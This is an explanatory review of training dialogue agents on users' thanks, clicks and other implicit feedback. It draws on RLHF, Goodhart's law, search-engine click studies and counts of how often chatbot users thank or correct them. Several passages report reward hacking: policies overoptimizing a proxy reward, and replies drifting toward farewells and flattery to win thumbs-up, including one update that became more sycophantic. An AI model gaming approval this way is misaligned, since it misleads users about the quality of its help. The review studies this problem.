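# Users' thanks and satisfaction as a training reward for dialogue agents

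## What does it mean to train an agent on its users' thanks?

A dialogue agent is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, that holds a conversation with a person. Companies train these agents partly on human judgments of their replies. Some of those judgments come from users, who thank the agent, complain, click a thumbs-up or leave. Training on users' thanks and satisfaction means turning these reactions into a number and adjusting the agent to raise that number. Researchers want to know whether this makes an agent more helpful or only better at drawing thanks.

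Suppose a tenant who is about to move out asks a chatbot how much notice to give the landlord. The chatbot answers thirty days and drafts a letter. The tenant asks for a friendlier tone, gets a new draft, types "Thanks!" and closes the window, without having checked the lease, which requires sixty days. The tenant may be thanking the chatbot for the thirty-day answer, for the letter, or only for the new tone, or may end every conversation this way. A developer who uses the thanks as a reward has to decide which reply to credit, and may end up rewarding the wrong notice period along with the friendlier letter.

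### From a reaction to a reward

The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text one word or part of a word at a time, drawing each from probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. Those probabilities make up the agent's policy, which is its way of choosing replies. Given the conversation so far, the policy makes some replies likely and others very unlikely.

Reinforcement learning changes a policy by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that measures the room temperature, turns the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. Over many rounds, the choices that lead to reward become more likely, until the heater comes on when the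 room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

No thermometer exists for a good reply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what score a reply deserves. They usually train it on comparisons. An annotator sees two replies to the same request, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each a score, $r_A$ and $r_B$, and training adjusts the scores until this formula fits the annotators' choices:

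$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the scores are equal, A wins half the time. With a one-point lead, A wins about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88%. The policy then writes replies to a set of requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely.

This can carry the policy a long way from the sensible model it started as, so developers subtract a charge for distance, the KL penalty. Training then pushes up

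$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the conversation, $y$ the reply, $\pi$ the new policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the old one, and $\beta$ the size of the charge. The KL divergence takes the replies that the new policy writes and averages the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. Suppose the old policy ended one reply in a thousand with a fond goodbye, and the new one ends every reply that way but is otherwise the same. The divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. With $\beta$ at 0.01 the habit costs 0.069 points of reward, and if goodbyes earn more than that, training will favour them. The penalty puts a price on change of any sort, good or bad.

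### Paid judges and ordinary users

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for training on paid comparisons when they built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired forty contractors through a screening test and had them rank the model's replies, four to nine at a time, on requests drawn from a pool of about 33,000. The contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which was over a hundred times its size. The team acknowledged that the training aligned the model to the stated preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

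Such data is expensive. Lambert says a smaller contract costs about $500,000, and that the batches arrive over several weeks and many of the early ones are wasted.

Users give feedback without being paid. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) argue in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* that people already tell a chatbot how it is doing, as they would tell a human partner, and that the supply of this feedback grows with every conversation. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that annotated data grows only "with labeling budgets". They add that annotators judge requests out of context, while a user reacts in the middle of a real task and has needs that shift over time. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, that the experts who annotate data under a company's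 guidelines may not want what everyday users want.

There is some evidence that the variety of users matters. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on chat datasets of equal size, and the models were better when the data came from ten times as many users. Using unprompted reactions also avoids the need for surveys, which can disrupt the conversation, as Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*.

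Developers give up control when they train on users' thanks. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes user feedback as "abundant and inexpensive but often noisy and inconsistent". Part of the noise arises because users don't compare replies. An annotator compares two replies to the same request, so the judge and the request stay the same and only the reply differs. The tenant saw one reply at a time. If a developer compares the thanked reply with an unthanked one from another conversation, the user and the task differ too, and either could explain the thanks.

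Han and colleagues used a simple method to turn users' reactions into a reward. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply. The team labelled each reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it had none, so a reply that nobody reacted to got the same label as one that somebody disliked. They then trained a reward model on a million examples to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages had received one, so the team raised the share of examples with hearts in the training data to 10%.

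### Three kinds of user cue

A user cue is anything a user says or does that may show how well the agent did. Cues come in three kinds, which differ in what the user has to do to produce them.

Conversational cues are in the words of the chat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort them into thanks or praise, repeated or rephrased requests, complaints with a correction ("No, I wanted..."), complaints without one ("That's incorrect"), and requests for clarification. These cues have content as well as polarity (being positive or negative). If the tenant had written "no, my lease says sixty", the message would have shown what a better reply contains.

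Behavioural cues are things the user does, such as leaving, returning the next day, copying an answer or keeping an edit. Button ratings are the thumbs and emoji that a user chooses to click.

People have different reasons for producing each kind of feedback. A correction helps the user get a better answer, whereas thanking the agent, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues note, has less practical use. Someone who copies a paragraph wants the paragraph and may not be thinking of rating it. A thumbs-up takes an extra click and doesn't help the user in the current conversation. So users will omit each of the three kinds for different reasons, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

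The research literature makes them easy to confuse, because papers use the phrase "implicit feedback" for all three. To Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, it means clicks, copies and skips. Other authors draw the line elsewhere:

| Work | What counts as implicit | What it contrasts with |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Clicks, copies, skips | Ratings and paired comparisons |
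| Han and colleagues | Heart reactions on a button | Expert annotators' judgments |
| Liu and colleagues | Follow-up messages, including praise and rephrased requests | Asking the user directly |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Moving on to the next question without comment | "Thank you!", "that's wrong", a repeated request |
| Jin and colleagues | Disengagement, frustration | Corrections and clarifications |
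| Lambert | Asking for a new reply, closing the tab, an angry message | Annotators' preference data |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues would class the tenant's "Thanks!" as explicit feedback, but Liu and colleagues, who adopt their categories, would class it as implicit. So a claim that "implicit feedback improves models" could be based on copied answers, hearts or complaints, and readers need to check which.

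### Four tests of a valid reward

A cue is a valid reward if training an agent to get more of it makes the agent more helpful. That breaks down into four questions:

1. Does the cue track help?
2. Is it missing at random?
3. Does it mean the same from everyone?
4. Does it still track help once training pushes an agent to produce it?

Thanks track help if, among similar requests, thanked replies help more often than the rest, even if some thanked replies are bad. But Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for going along with "jailbreaks", attempts to talk it into harmful tasks. Peng and colleagues also found users complaining when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. The problem with the tenant's thanks is that they came before anyone had opened the lease.

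Most replies draw no clear verdict; in the chats that Peng and colleagues sampled, about 1% of follow-up messages were positive. Such gaps are harmless if they fall evenly on good and bad replies. Statisticians say that data are missing at random when, given everything on record, the chance of a gap does not depend on the missing value. Wang and colleagues give a compact way to see what goes wrong otherwise. Let $Y^*$ be 1 if the user liked the reply and 0 if not, and let $T$ be 1 if this is an occasion on which the user would act on a liking, for instance by copying the text. The developer sees only

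$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

A copy therefore means that the user liked the reply, but a missing copy could mean either a bad reply or a good one that the user had no reason to copy. $T$ also depends on the task, because people copy good factual answers into their notes but seldom copy small talk, even when they enjoy it. Suppose an agent gives 100 factual answers and 100 chatty replies, and users like 80 of each. If they copy 60% of the factual answers they like and 5% of the chatty replies they like, the log will contain 48 copies of factual answers and 4 of chatty replies. A developer who counts every uncopied reply as a failure will conclude that the factual answers succeeded twelve times as often.

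A reward model usually pools its users, so it matters whether a cue means the same thing from each of them. If one person thanks the agent after every reply and another only after an exceptional one, the second person's thanks are stronger evidence of a good reply, but the first person's make up far more of the data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chat models in a live product, reports that the ratio of positive to negative labels also varied considerably with the purpose of the conversation, such as romantic role-play.

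### A good measurement can be a bad target

The remaining test, whether a cue survives training, differs from the other three because a cue can pass them all and still fail it. A thermometer on the wall normally gives a good measurement of the room's temperature. But suppose the thermostat could also switch on a small lamp beside the thermometer. The thermostat is rewarded for the reading, so training would favour using the lamp if that were the easier way to reach 70°F, and the room would stay cold. The thermometer would still measure the air around its bulb accurately, but after training the temperature of that air would no longer match the rest of the room.

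Economists and computer scientists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the popular wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Users' thanks are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal.

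*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law, and they are not equally dangerous. In the regressional kind, the proxy is merely an imperfect guide, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. The share of the apparent gain that is real is then

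$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, only half the gain is real. Even so, more training never makes things worse. Users who say "thanks" at random would cause only this kind of shortfall.

In the extremal kind, optimization can reverse the gain by moving the policy out of the range in which the proxy and the goal went together. Among ordinary replies, warmth and help may well rise together, but that is weak evidence about replies warmer than any in the data. In the causal kind, the proxy and the goal go together, but the proxy doesn't bring about the goal. For example, users tend to give thanks at the end of a finished task, but a policy can end a conversation without finishing the task. In the adversarial kind, another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends.

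To measure the whole effect, Gao and colleagues let a large reward model play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and then optimized policies against the small ones. The true score first rose and then fell, while the policy kept gaining on the proxy. When they simply picked the best of $n$ replies by proxy score, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

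where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the size of the KL penalty). The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall. A KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier along the same curve, though the authors warn that this result may depend on their settings.

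*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model trained on medical questions with a checklist as its reward. A separate score that stood in for true quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the checklist score kept rising to 72%.

Optimizing a proxy such as users' thanks does not always lower the quality of replies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every reply still ranks them all correctly, so choosing the top scorer does no harm. Harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour something that the policy can produce more of.

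Users' approval is often more useful for measuring an agent than for training it. *CharacterFlywheel* describes models that predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or carry on talking. In a small study, these agreed closely with the developers' ordinary reward model about which version of the agent was better. But the developers judged the predicted thumbs-up unsuitable as a target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the highest-scoring replies would include farewells and flattery. Users also tended to click after the final answer but not after a clarifying question, such as the one the tenant's chatbot needed to ask about the lease. This favoured long answers over asking first.

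 reported a similar split in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025): a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", yet an update that used thumbs data as one of its rewards came out markedly more flattering.

A strong correlation between thanks and help in a company's existing logs is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that thanks will still indicate help after training, because the logged replies come from a policy that had not yet been trained to win thanks. Testing this requires training an agent on thanks and then measuring help by other means, such as checking whether the tenant gave long enough notice.

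## What did search engines and voice assistants learn about reading satisfaction from behaviour?

Search engine developers ran short of human judgments long before chatbot developers did. A search engine takes a query, the words a person types, and returns a ranked list of links. Users' clicks are a free substitute for paid judgments of how well each link fits the query. One algorithm from 1996 moved clicked links nearer the top of its ranking. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) reports that the first commercial search engine to use clicks was Direct Hit, which had not published its method.

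In *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information*, Agichtein, Brill and Dumais ran a test on 3,000 queries and 12 million user interactions with a popular search engine. Including users' behaviour in the ranking significantly improved the order of the top results. But most early systems were built on the assumption that a click endorses the page, and few people had checked this.

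### Clicks work better as comparisons than as verdicts

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues used an eye-tracker to find out what a click means. They recorded which results 34 Cornell undergraduates looked at before clicking, as the students used Google to answer ten questions. One question asked for the homepage of a statistician called Michael Jordan. Separately, five judges ranked the results by how promising they seemed, without knowing Google's order.

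In a second round, with 22 more students, a program between the browser and Google controlled the order of the results without any of the students suspecting anything. One group saw Google's own order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole list in reverse order.

The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. This could be because Google usually puts the better result first, so the team separated the searches by which result the judges preferred. When the judges preferred the first result, 19 searches in the normal condition led to a click on it alone and 1 to a click on the second alone. When they preferred the second, the first still got more clicks, with 5 searches to 2, although the second should have got more if only quality mattered. The corresponding counts for the swapped page were 10 and 7. These numbers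 are small, but the difference is statistically significant in both conditions. Joachims and colleagues attributed it to trust in the search engine. The effect of a result's place on the page is called position bias.

Clicks also depend on what else is on the page, and people shown a poor list still pick something from it. When the results were shown in reverse order, students clicked results that the judges had ranked lower, with an average rank of 2.45 compared with 2.10 in the normal condition, where 1 is the best.

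So a click is weak evidence that a page is good, but much stronger evidence that the page is better than one the user skipped. The eye-tracker showed that students who clicked the third result had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74% of the time, so those who clicked the third and not the second had probably seen the second and decided against it. The rule "a clicked result is better than the skipped results above it" agreed with the judges in 80.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for the judges' agreement with one another. The rule did no worse when the results were shown in reverse order. When the judges rated the full pages instead of the short summaries on the results page, the rule agreed with them in 78.2% of cases, and they agreed with one another in 86.4%.

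The rule works because it counts a click only when the user has chosen a result over one ranked higher. A different rule, that a clicked result is better than the unclicked one just below it, looked even more accurate in the first round, at 84.1%. But Google's order was mostly right, so that rule would have been 62.4% accurate even if users had always clicked the top link. When the list was reversed, the rule's accuracy fell to 70%.

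The same check would be useful for chatbots, because the accuracy of a cue such as thanks means little unless it is compared with the score of a user who thanks the agent regardless of quality. If 80% of an agent's replies are good, a user who thanks it every time will be right 80% of the time, but the thanks will contain no information about which replies were good.

### Time on the page and the next query

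A click shows that a link looked promising, and what the user does next may show whether it was. In *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (2005), Fox, Karnawat and colleagues used a specially equipped browser to compare people's behaviour with their own ratings of satisfaction. A combination of clicks, dwell time (the time spent on a page) and how people ended a session predicted the ratings well. Longer visits went with greater satisfaction. Later researchers commonly counted a click as a sign of satisfaction if the user stayed on the page for at least 30 seconds.

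Dwell time can also mislead. Joachims and colleagues cite a study by Kelly and Belkin in which reading time did not indicate whether a document was relevant, because it varied so much between people and tasks. Users may also stay on a page for a long time without finding what they want. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013) describes a user who searched for "greenfield, mn accident", opened a page and stayed for 36 seconds. The user then typed a longer query about a woman who had died in an accident there. The first page described a different accident, from two years earlier. The 30-second rule would count the first search as a success, and only the next query shows that it failed.

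Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft tested how well a user's next query could be used to judge whether the previous one had satisfied them. They took about 6,000 pairs of consecutive queries from a commercial search engine's logs. At least three annotators reviewed each session and judged whether the first query had satisfied the user. The team then tried to predict those judgments from different kinds of evidence.

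| Evidence that the first query succeeded | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| At least one click | 39% |
| A click with at least 30 seconds on the page | 56% |
| A click with at least 50 seconds on the page | 61% |
| The next query does not rephrase the first | 79% |
| Clicks and rephrasing together | 84% |

The paper's figures imply that about 60% of these queries had failed, so always guessing failure would have beaten the 30-second rule. Users clicked something in 78% of the failed queries but only 64% of the successful ones.

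That result is weaker evidence against clicks than it seems. The sample included only queries that were followed by another in the same session, which excluded searches that ended with one satisfying click. In a separate week of logs, a third of queries had no next query. The annotators could also see the second query when they judged the first, which probably made rephrasing look like a better predictor than it is.

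Still, rephrasing is better evidence of failure than its absence is of success. When the system detected a rephrased query, the annotators agreed 98% of the time that the first one had failed. When it detected none, they called the first query a success only 65% of the time, since some people give up or try something else instead of rephrasing.

Rephrased queries are hard to recognize. "Weather in new york city" and "hotels in new york city" share most of their words but ask for different things. Someone looking up the heights of several celebrities will type several nearly identical queries and may be satisfied with every answer. A simple rule based on shared words and a five-minute limit was right 77% of the time. Accuracy rose to 87% with a model that treated phrases such as "new york city" as single units and also compared the two queries' search results.

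People often complete a search task even after a query fails. Hassan and colleagues also looked at tasks that the searchers themselves had rated, and found that 90% of tasks with a single query succeeded, as did 71% of those with five. A developer who treated every rephrased query as a sign that the task had failed would be wrong most of the time.

### Leaving without a word

Some users neither click a result nor search again, which is called abandonment. Search companies used to count it as a failure and tried to reduce it. But by the late 2000s, results pages often showed the weather, a share price or a shop's phone number directly, so users who read the answer there had no reason to click.

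*Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) introduced the term "good abandonment" for a search in which the results page met the user's need without a click or further query. Li, Huffman and Tokuda, who worked at Google, sampled abandoned queries from a week of logs in autumn 2008. They took 400 phone queries and 400 computer queries each from the United States and Japan, and 1,000 of each type from China. They counted a query as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. They then assessed whether an ideal results page could have answered each query.

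| Country | Abandoned queries on phones that a results page could have answered | The same on computers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These rates are upper bounds, because they include queries that the authors marked only as "maybe" and describe what a perfect page could have done. When the authors looked at the pages Google had returned, they judged, without asking the users, that the page had clearly or possibly met the need in about 70% of these cases on phones and 56% on computers. An outsider can easily misjudge a search. While watching a basketball game, one of the authors searched for "iupui", the initials of one of the teams, only to find out which university it was. He read the name on the results page and put his phone away. To an outsider, the query looks like a search for a website, which a results page alone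 can't satisfy.

The differences between devices were large in every country. The paper suggests that pages loaded so slowly on phones that people worded their queries to get an answer on the results page itself, and that phone users more often had simple questions. Weather made up 18% of the potentially good abandonments on phones in China and under 1% on computers there. In the United States, searches for local addresses and phone numbers made up 43% of the potentially good abandonments on phones. On phones in China, such local searches made up less than 3%, and the results pages often handled them badly. The paper suggests that people there may have stopped trying them after earlier failures. If so, local search produced few bad signals, even though it worked badly, because users had learned not to use it.

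A developer who scores every silent exit as a failure will therefore penalize an answer for being complete. Scoring every one as a success is also wrong, because even by the upper-bound estimates, no results page could have answered 45% to 81% of abandoned queries. What a silent exit means depends on the question, the device and the country. *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) still described telling good abandonment from bad as a hard problem seven years later.

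### Voice assistants had fewer clicks to read

Voice assistants such as Siri, Cortana and Alexa made the shortage of clicks worse because they often answer aloud or with a short panel on the screen. *Predicting User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues, 2016), a paper mostly from Microsoft, reports that users of one commercial assistant clicked 0.30 times per results page, compared with 0.67 in ordinary mobile search.

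The team asked 60 students in a quiet room to carry out eight tasks by voice on a phone, such as choosing a restaurant and getting directions to it. After each task, the students rated their satisfaction out of five. The team counted a four or five as satisfied, which was the rating for 64% of tasks, and trained a model to use what the student had done to predict whether they were satisfied.

Given only queries and clicks, the model was right 71% of the time, largely because it usually predicted "satisfied". It recognized 93% of the satisfied cases but only 30% of the dissatisfied ones. Always guessing "satisfied" would have been right 64% of the time.

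Kiseleva and colleagues then added two kinds of evidence. One was whether consecutive requests sounded alike. If the assistant transcribes "WhatsApp" as "what's up" and gets it right when the user repeats it, the two transcripts share little text. A standard pronunciation code turns both into WTSP, so the model can detect the repeated request.

The other was movement on the screen, including swipes and an estimate of how long the student had spent reading each answer. The estimate multiplies the length of each period when the screen stayed still by the share of the screen that the answer filled, then adds the results. If an answer fills a third of the screen for three seconds, two-thirds for six seconds and a fifth for two seconds, the reading time is 1 + 4 + 0.4 = 5.4 seconds. Using all of this evidence raised the accuracy to 81%. The students were doing set tasks without noise or interruptions,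 so accuracy in daily use could be lower.

The study also gives a reason to judge whole tasks. In one of its examples, a user planning a weekend asks about the weather, then for hotels, then for the cheapest ones, then for directions. The assistant handles six requests correctly, then mishears "go back to first hotel" and loses track of the conversation, so the user has to start over. Scoring each reply separately gives six successes and one failure, even though the user has lost most of the work. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2016), by the same group, argues that assistants need to be evaluated by task or session for this reason.

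Smart speakers also lack a screen, and Hashemi, Williams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring User Satisfaction on Smart Speaker Intelligent Assistants* that the usual measures of satisfaction rely on clicks and scrolling. They instead measured satisfaction from users' requests, using numerical representations that reflect what the user was trying to do.

### Learning from a second attempt

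A rephrased request can help detect failure, and it often also shows what the first request meant. In the 2007 extension of the eye-tracking study, about 40% of the queries in the second round drew no click. When a student rephrased one of these and then clicked a result, the judges preferred the clicked page to the top result of the earlier query in 85.4% of cases, almost as often as they agreed with one another. Joachims and colleagues give the example of someone who searches for "oed", clicks nothing, then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks a result. That page is probably a good result for "oed" too, even if it doesn't contain those letters.

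The evidence was much weaker when the student had clicked something in the earlier list. A result the student skipped there was worse than one clicked later in only 68% of cases. When the lists were reversed and the results were judged by their summaries, the figure was 55%, close to chance. The researchers suspect that people were comparing the new results with a list they could no longer see.

Amazon's engineers have applied the same idea to Alexa, which can learn from users who rephrase a failed request. Suppose many people ask for a song by a slightly wrong title, get the wrong track, then ask again with the right title and let it play. Alexa can learn to treat the wrong title as a request for that song, without an annotator hearing either version. One person's second request might be a change of mind, so the method depends on many users making the same correction.

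This is a safer use of user cues than rewarding whatever pleases people. The second request specifies the correction, and its success is fairly easy to check when the task is to play a particular song, though much harder when the task is to advise a tenant on a lease.

### What carries over to chatbots

Abandonment affects chatbots more than search engines if developers train only on text. The last reply in a conversation has no follow-up message, so a method that learns from follow-up messages has to drop it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trained models on what users wrote after each reply. Its main dataset had about 20,000 conversations, but around 6,000 of these had only one request and one reply. The team trained on the other 14,000, which gave about 50,000 replies with a follow-up message.

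The final replies of those 14,000 conversations are missing too. If each conversation ended with a reply from the agent, the method left out about 20,000 of 70,000 replies, or 29%. Some of these will have answered the question so well that the user had nothing to add, and others will have made the user give up.

Suppose, for example, that an agent gives 70 good replies and 30 bad ones, and that users leave without a word after 60% of the good replies and 30% of the bad ones. Users then follow up on 28 good replies and 21 bad ones, so 43% of the replies with a follow-up are bad, although the true share is 30%. If users are more likely to leave after a bad reply, the follow-ups underestimate the share of bad replies instead. It's impossible to tell from the text alone which is happening. Behavioural cues, such as copying the reply or returning to the same question the next day, could help,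 and statistical methods can correct some of the bias.

The finding about rephrasing also applies to chat, though with caution. If a user asks the same thing again in different words, the previous reply probably failed. But people build on earlier messages much more in chat than in a search box. When the tenant asked for a friendlier letter, the first draft had been a useful step. Software that counts shared words would struggle to tell that request from a complaint. A better second reply also doesn't prove that the agent improved. In the eye-tracking study, Google's top result for a later query was more relevant than the one for an earlier query in 69% of pairs, because the students had learned to ask better questions.

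Dwell time is probably a poor measure of satisfaction with dialogue agents. Long replies take longer to read, so rewarding dwell time would reward length. Adjusting for the size of the reply, as Kiseleva and colleagues did for answers on a phone, partly fixes this, but it doesn't distinguish absorbed users from confused ones.

The most successful method from search compares a clicked result with the ones skipped above it. It has no direct counterpart in an ordinary chat, where the user has nothing to skip. A developer can get a similar comparison by showing two replies side by side, or by recording which version a user keeps after asking for another. Without such a comparison, thanks have the same weakness as clicks treated as endorsements. They reflect the user's expectations and existing trust in the agent as well as the quality of the reply.

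Search engines differ most from chatbots in that they don't talk to the people whose behaviour they learn from. A search engine mostly arranges pages that other people wrote, and it influences clicks through the order of the links and the summaries beneath them. Position bias therefore stays fairly stable, and engineers can measure it by swapping two links, since the pages behind them stay the same. A chatbot writes the whole reply. It can add "Glad I could help!", apologize before the user complains, or ask whether the answer was useful, and any of these might change what the user says next without making the answer more helpful. Training can also make such phrases more common.

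A chatbot developer could still borrow the design of the swapping experiment by running an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions of a product. All tenants would get the same thirty-day answer, but only one group's would end with a warm closing line. Any difference in thanks would then come from that line. The developer would need to repeat the test as training changed the agent's style.

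## How often do users thank, praise or correct a chatbot, and what do they mean by it?

Chatbot users correct the agent far more often than they thank it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues counted both by hand in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers took the first 300 conversations in which the user wrote more than once, dropped those that were offensive or not in English, and read the remaining 223. Feedback appeared 101 times, across 77 of these conversations.

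| Kind of cue | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Repeats or rewords the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Request for clarification | Asks for something the reply should have contained | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Complaint with a correction | Points out the error and how to fix it | "No. I wanted you to..." | 18 |
| Complaint without a correction | Points out the error only | "You're wrong" | 13 |
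| Positive feedback | Thanks the agent or confirms that it did well | "Thank you" | 9 |

The first four kinds count as negative, so there are about ten negative cases for every positive one. Requests for clarification are borderline, because they suggest that the reply was on the right track but left something out. Without those 24 cases, the ratio falls to between seven and eight to one.

The team then had the language model Mixtral label the 334,319 conversations in the collection that were long enough to contain a follow-up message. It labeled 173,859 cases as feedback, with about 15 negatives for each positive. Mixtral's instructions may have lowered the positive count, because they described all five kinds of feedback, including thanks, as things users write after the agent makes an error.

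Thanks are rare in other counts too. Peng and colleagues used a model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. The model labelled 82% of the messages neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Jin and colleagues put positive feedback at 1.25% of user messages and suggest the figure is low because satisfied users often just end the conversation. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the user's tone in 250,000 whole conversations. Users were blunt in 81.5% of them, giving terse, unsoftened commands, and rude in 0.9%. They were polite in 5.6%, but that category includes people who wrote "please" and never thanked the agent.

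### One study's complaint is another's approval

The studies differ much more on how many messages contain any feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations, using the same five kinds of feedback. In the 34 conversations they drew at random from WildChat, 92% of follow-up messages (165 of 179) contained feedback. Peng and colleagues, also using WildChat, found 18%.

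Most of that gap probably comes from how the papers define feedback. Liu and colleagues treat "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because it implies that the first plot fell short. Peng and colleagues looked for an explicit verdict, which this message doesn't give. When they later built a training set, they took a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement and counted it as mild approval. A request for more detail can therefore lower a reply's score under one scheme and raise it under the other.

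The choice has a large effect on the data. In the first sample, praise made up about 6% of the non-neutral messages. Peng and colleagues' figures imply that positive labels made up nearly 30% of the finished training set, which also left out neutral messages. Most of the increase came from follow-up questions and from neutral messages that closely resembled a nearby positive one. The team checked 20 of those neutral messages, and 18 seemed to follow a good reply.

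The annotations by Liu and colleagues also show how feedback changes as a conversation goes on.

| Position of the user's message | LMSYS messages with feedback | WildChat messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

Most of this feedback was negative, and praise stayed rare throughout. The rate probably rises over the LMSYS conversations because users who get a good answer early tend to leave, so the later rows contain only people who still wanted something. The rise therefore doesn't show that agents get worse the longer people talk to them. The LMSYS rates also overstate how common feedback is in the whole collection, because Liu and colleagues reused conversations in which the earlier team had already found feedback.

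### Corrections help the user and thanks usually don't

Don-Yehiya and colleagues say users rarely thank an agent because they gain less from thanking it than from correcting it. If that is right, the number of corrections depends on whether users expect the agent to make use of them. They compared their count with 100 conversations from a 2019 chatbot dataset, in which annotators had found 48 errors by the chatbot but only 11 cases of negative feedback. The newer conversations had about 41 cases of negative feedback per hundred. The researchers suggest that people now expect more of chatbots and talk to them more naturally. In the older data, at least three-quarters of the errors drew no complaint, so the lack of a correction was very weak evidence of a good reply.

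Users' corrections are also sometimes wrong. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which sorts messages that people sent to ChatGPT, includes one from a user who objected, "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong". The friend's mark may have had nothing to do with the answer, but the user gave a reason, which a developer could check.

A bare "thanks" gives a developer nothing to check and doesn't show what to change. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) extracts feedback from conversations to revise the replies, but first discards every case coded as positive feedback (UR5 in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' scheme).

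### What people do by saying thanks

People say thank you for reasons besides gratitude for a good answer. In *Opening Up Closings* (1973), the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks showed that people seldom end a telephone call abruptly. One of them first says something like "okay" or "well", which adds nothing new but lets the other bring up anything left to say. If neither has anything, they say goodbye. In the 1990s, the linguist Guy Aston studied how service encounters end and argued that thanks help both sides manage the ending as well as express gratitude.

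Users who thank a chatbot at the end of a conversation do so in much the same way. The examples in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* include "ok thank you!", "okay thank you" and "Thank you and have a great day!" The paper describes such messages as social gestures that often come at the close of a successful exchange. They are therefore some evidence of success, but they also show that the user is the sort of person who says goodbye to a program, when most users just close the window.

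*Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) traces users' politeness toward chatbots to ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed. ELIZA had only a limited stock of responses, yet many of its users treated it with a politeness they normally kept for people.

Thanks can also soften a new demand. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) gives a real prompt that begins "Great work thank you, great length!" and then reminds the chatbot not to move ahead to later topics. Between people, the opening would make the reminder easier to take. The paper points out that a chatbot has no such feelings to protect, but people write this way anyway. The praise for the length may well be sincere, in which case the user approves of one feature of the reply and asks for a change to another. Liu and colleagues found a few mixed messages of this kind, such as "Good answer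 could you please continue from 17 step". Their scheme allowed one label per message, so they had to choose whether to count the praise or the request.

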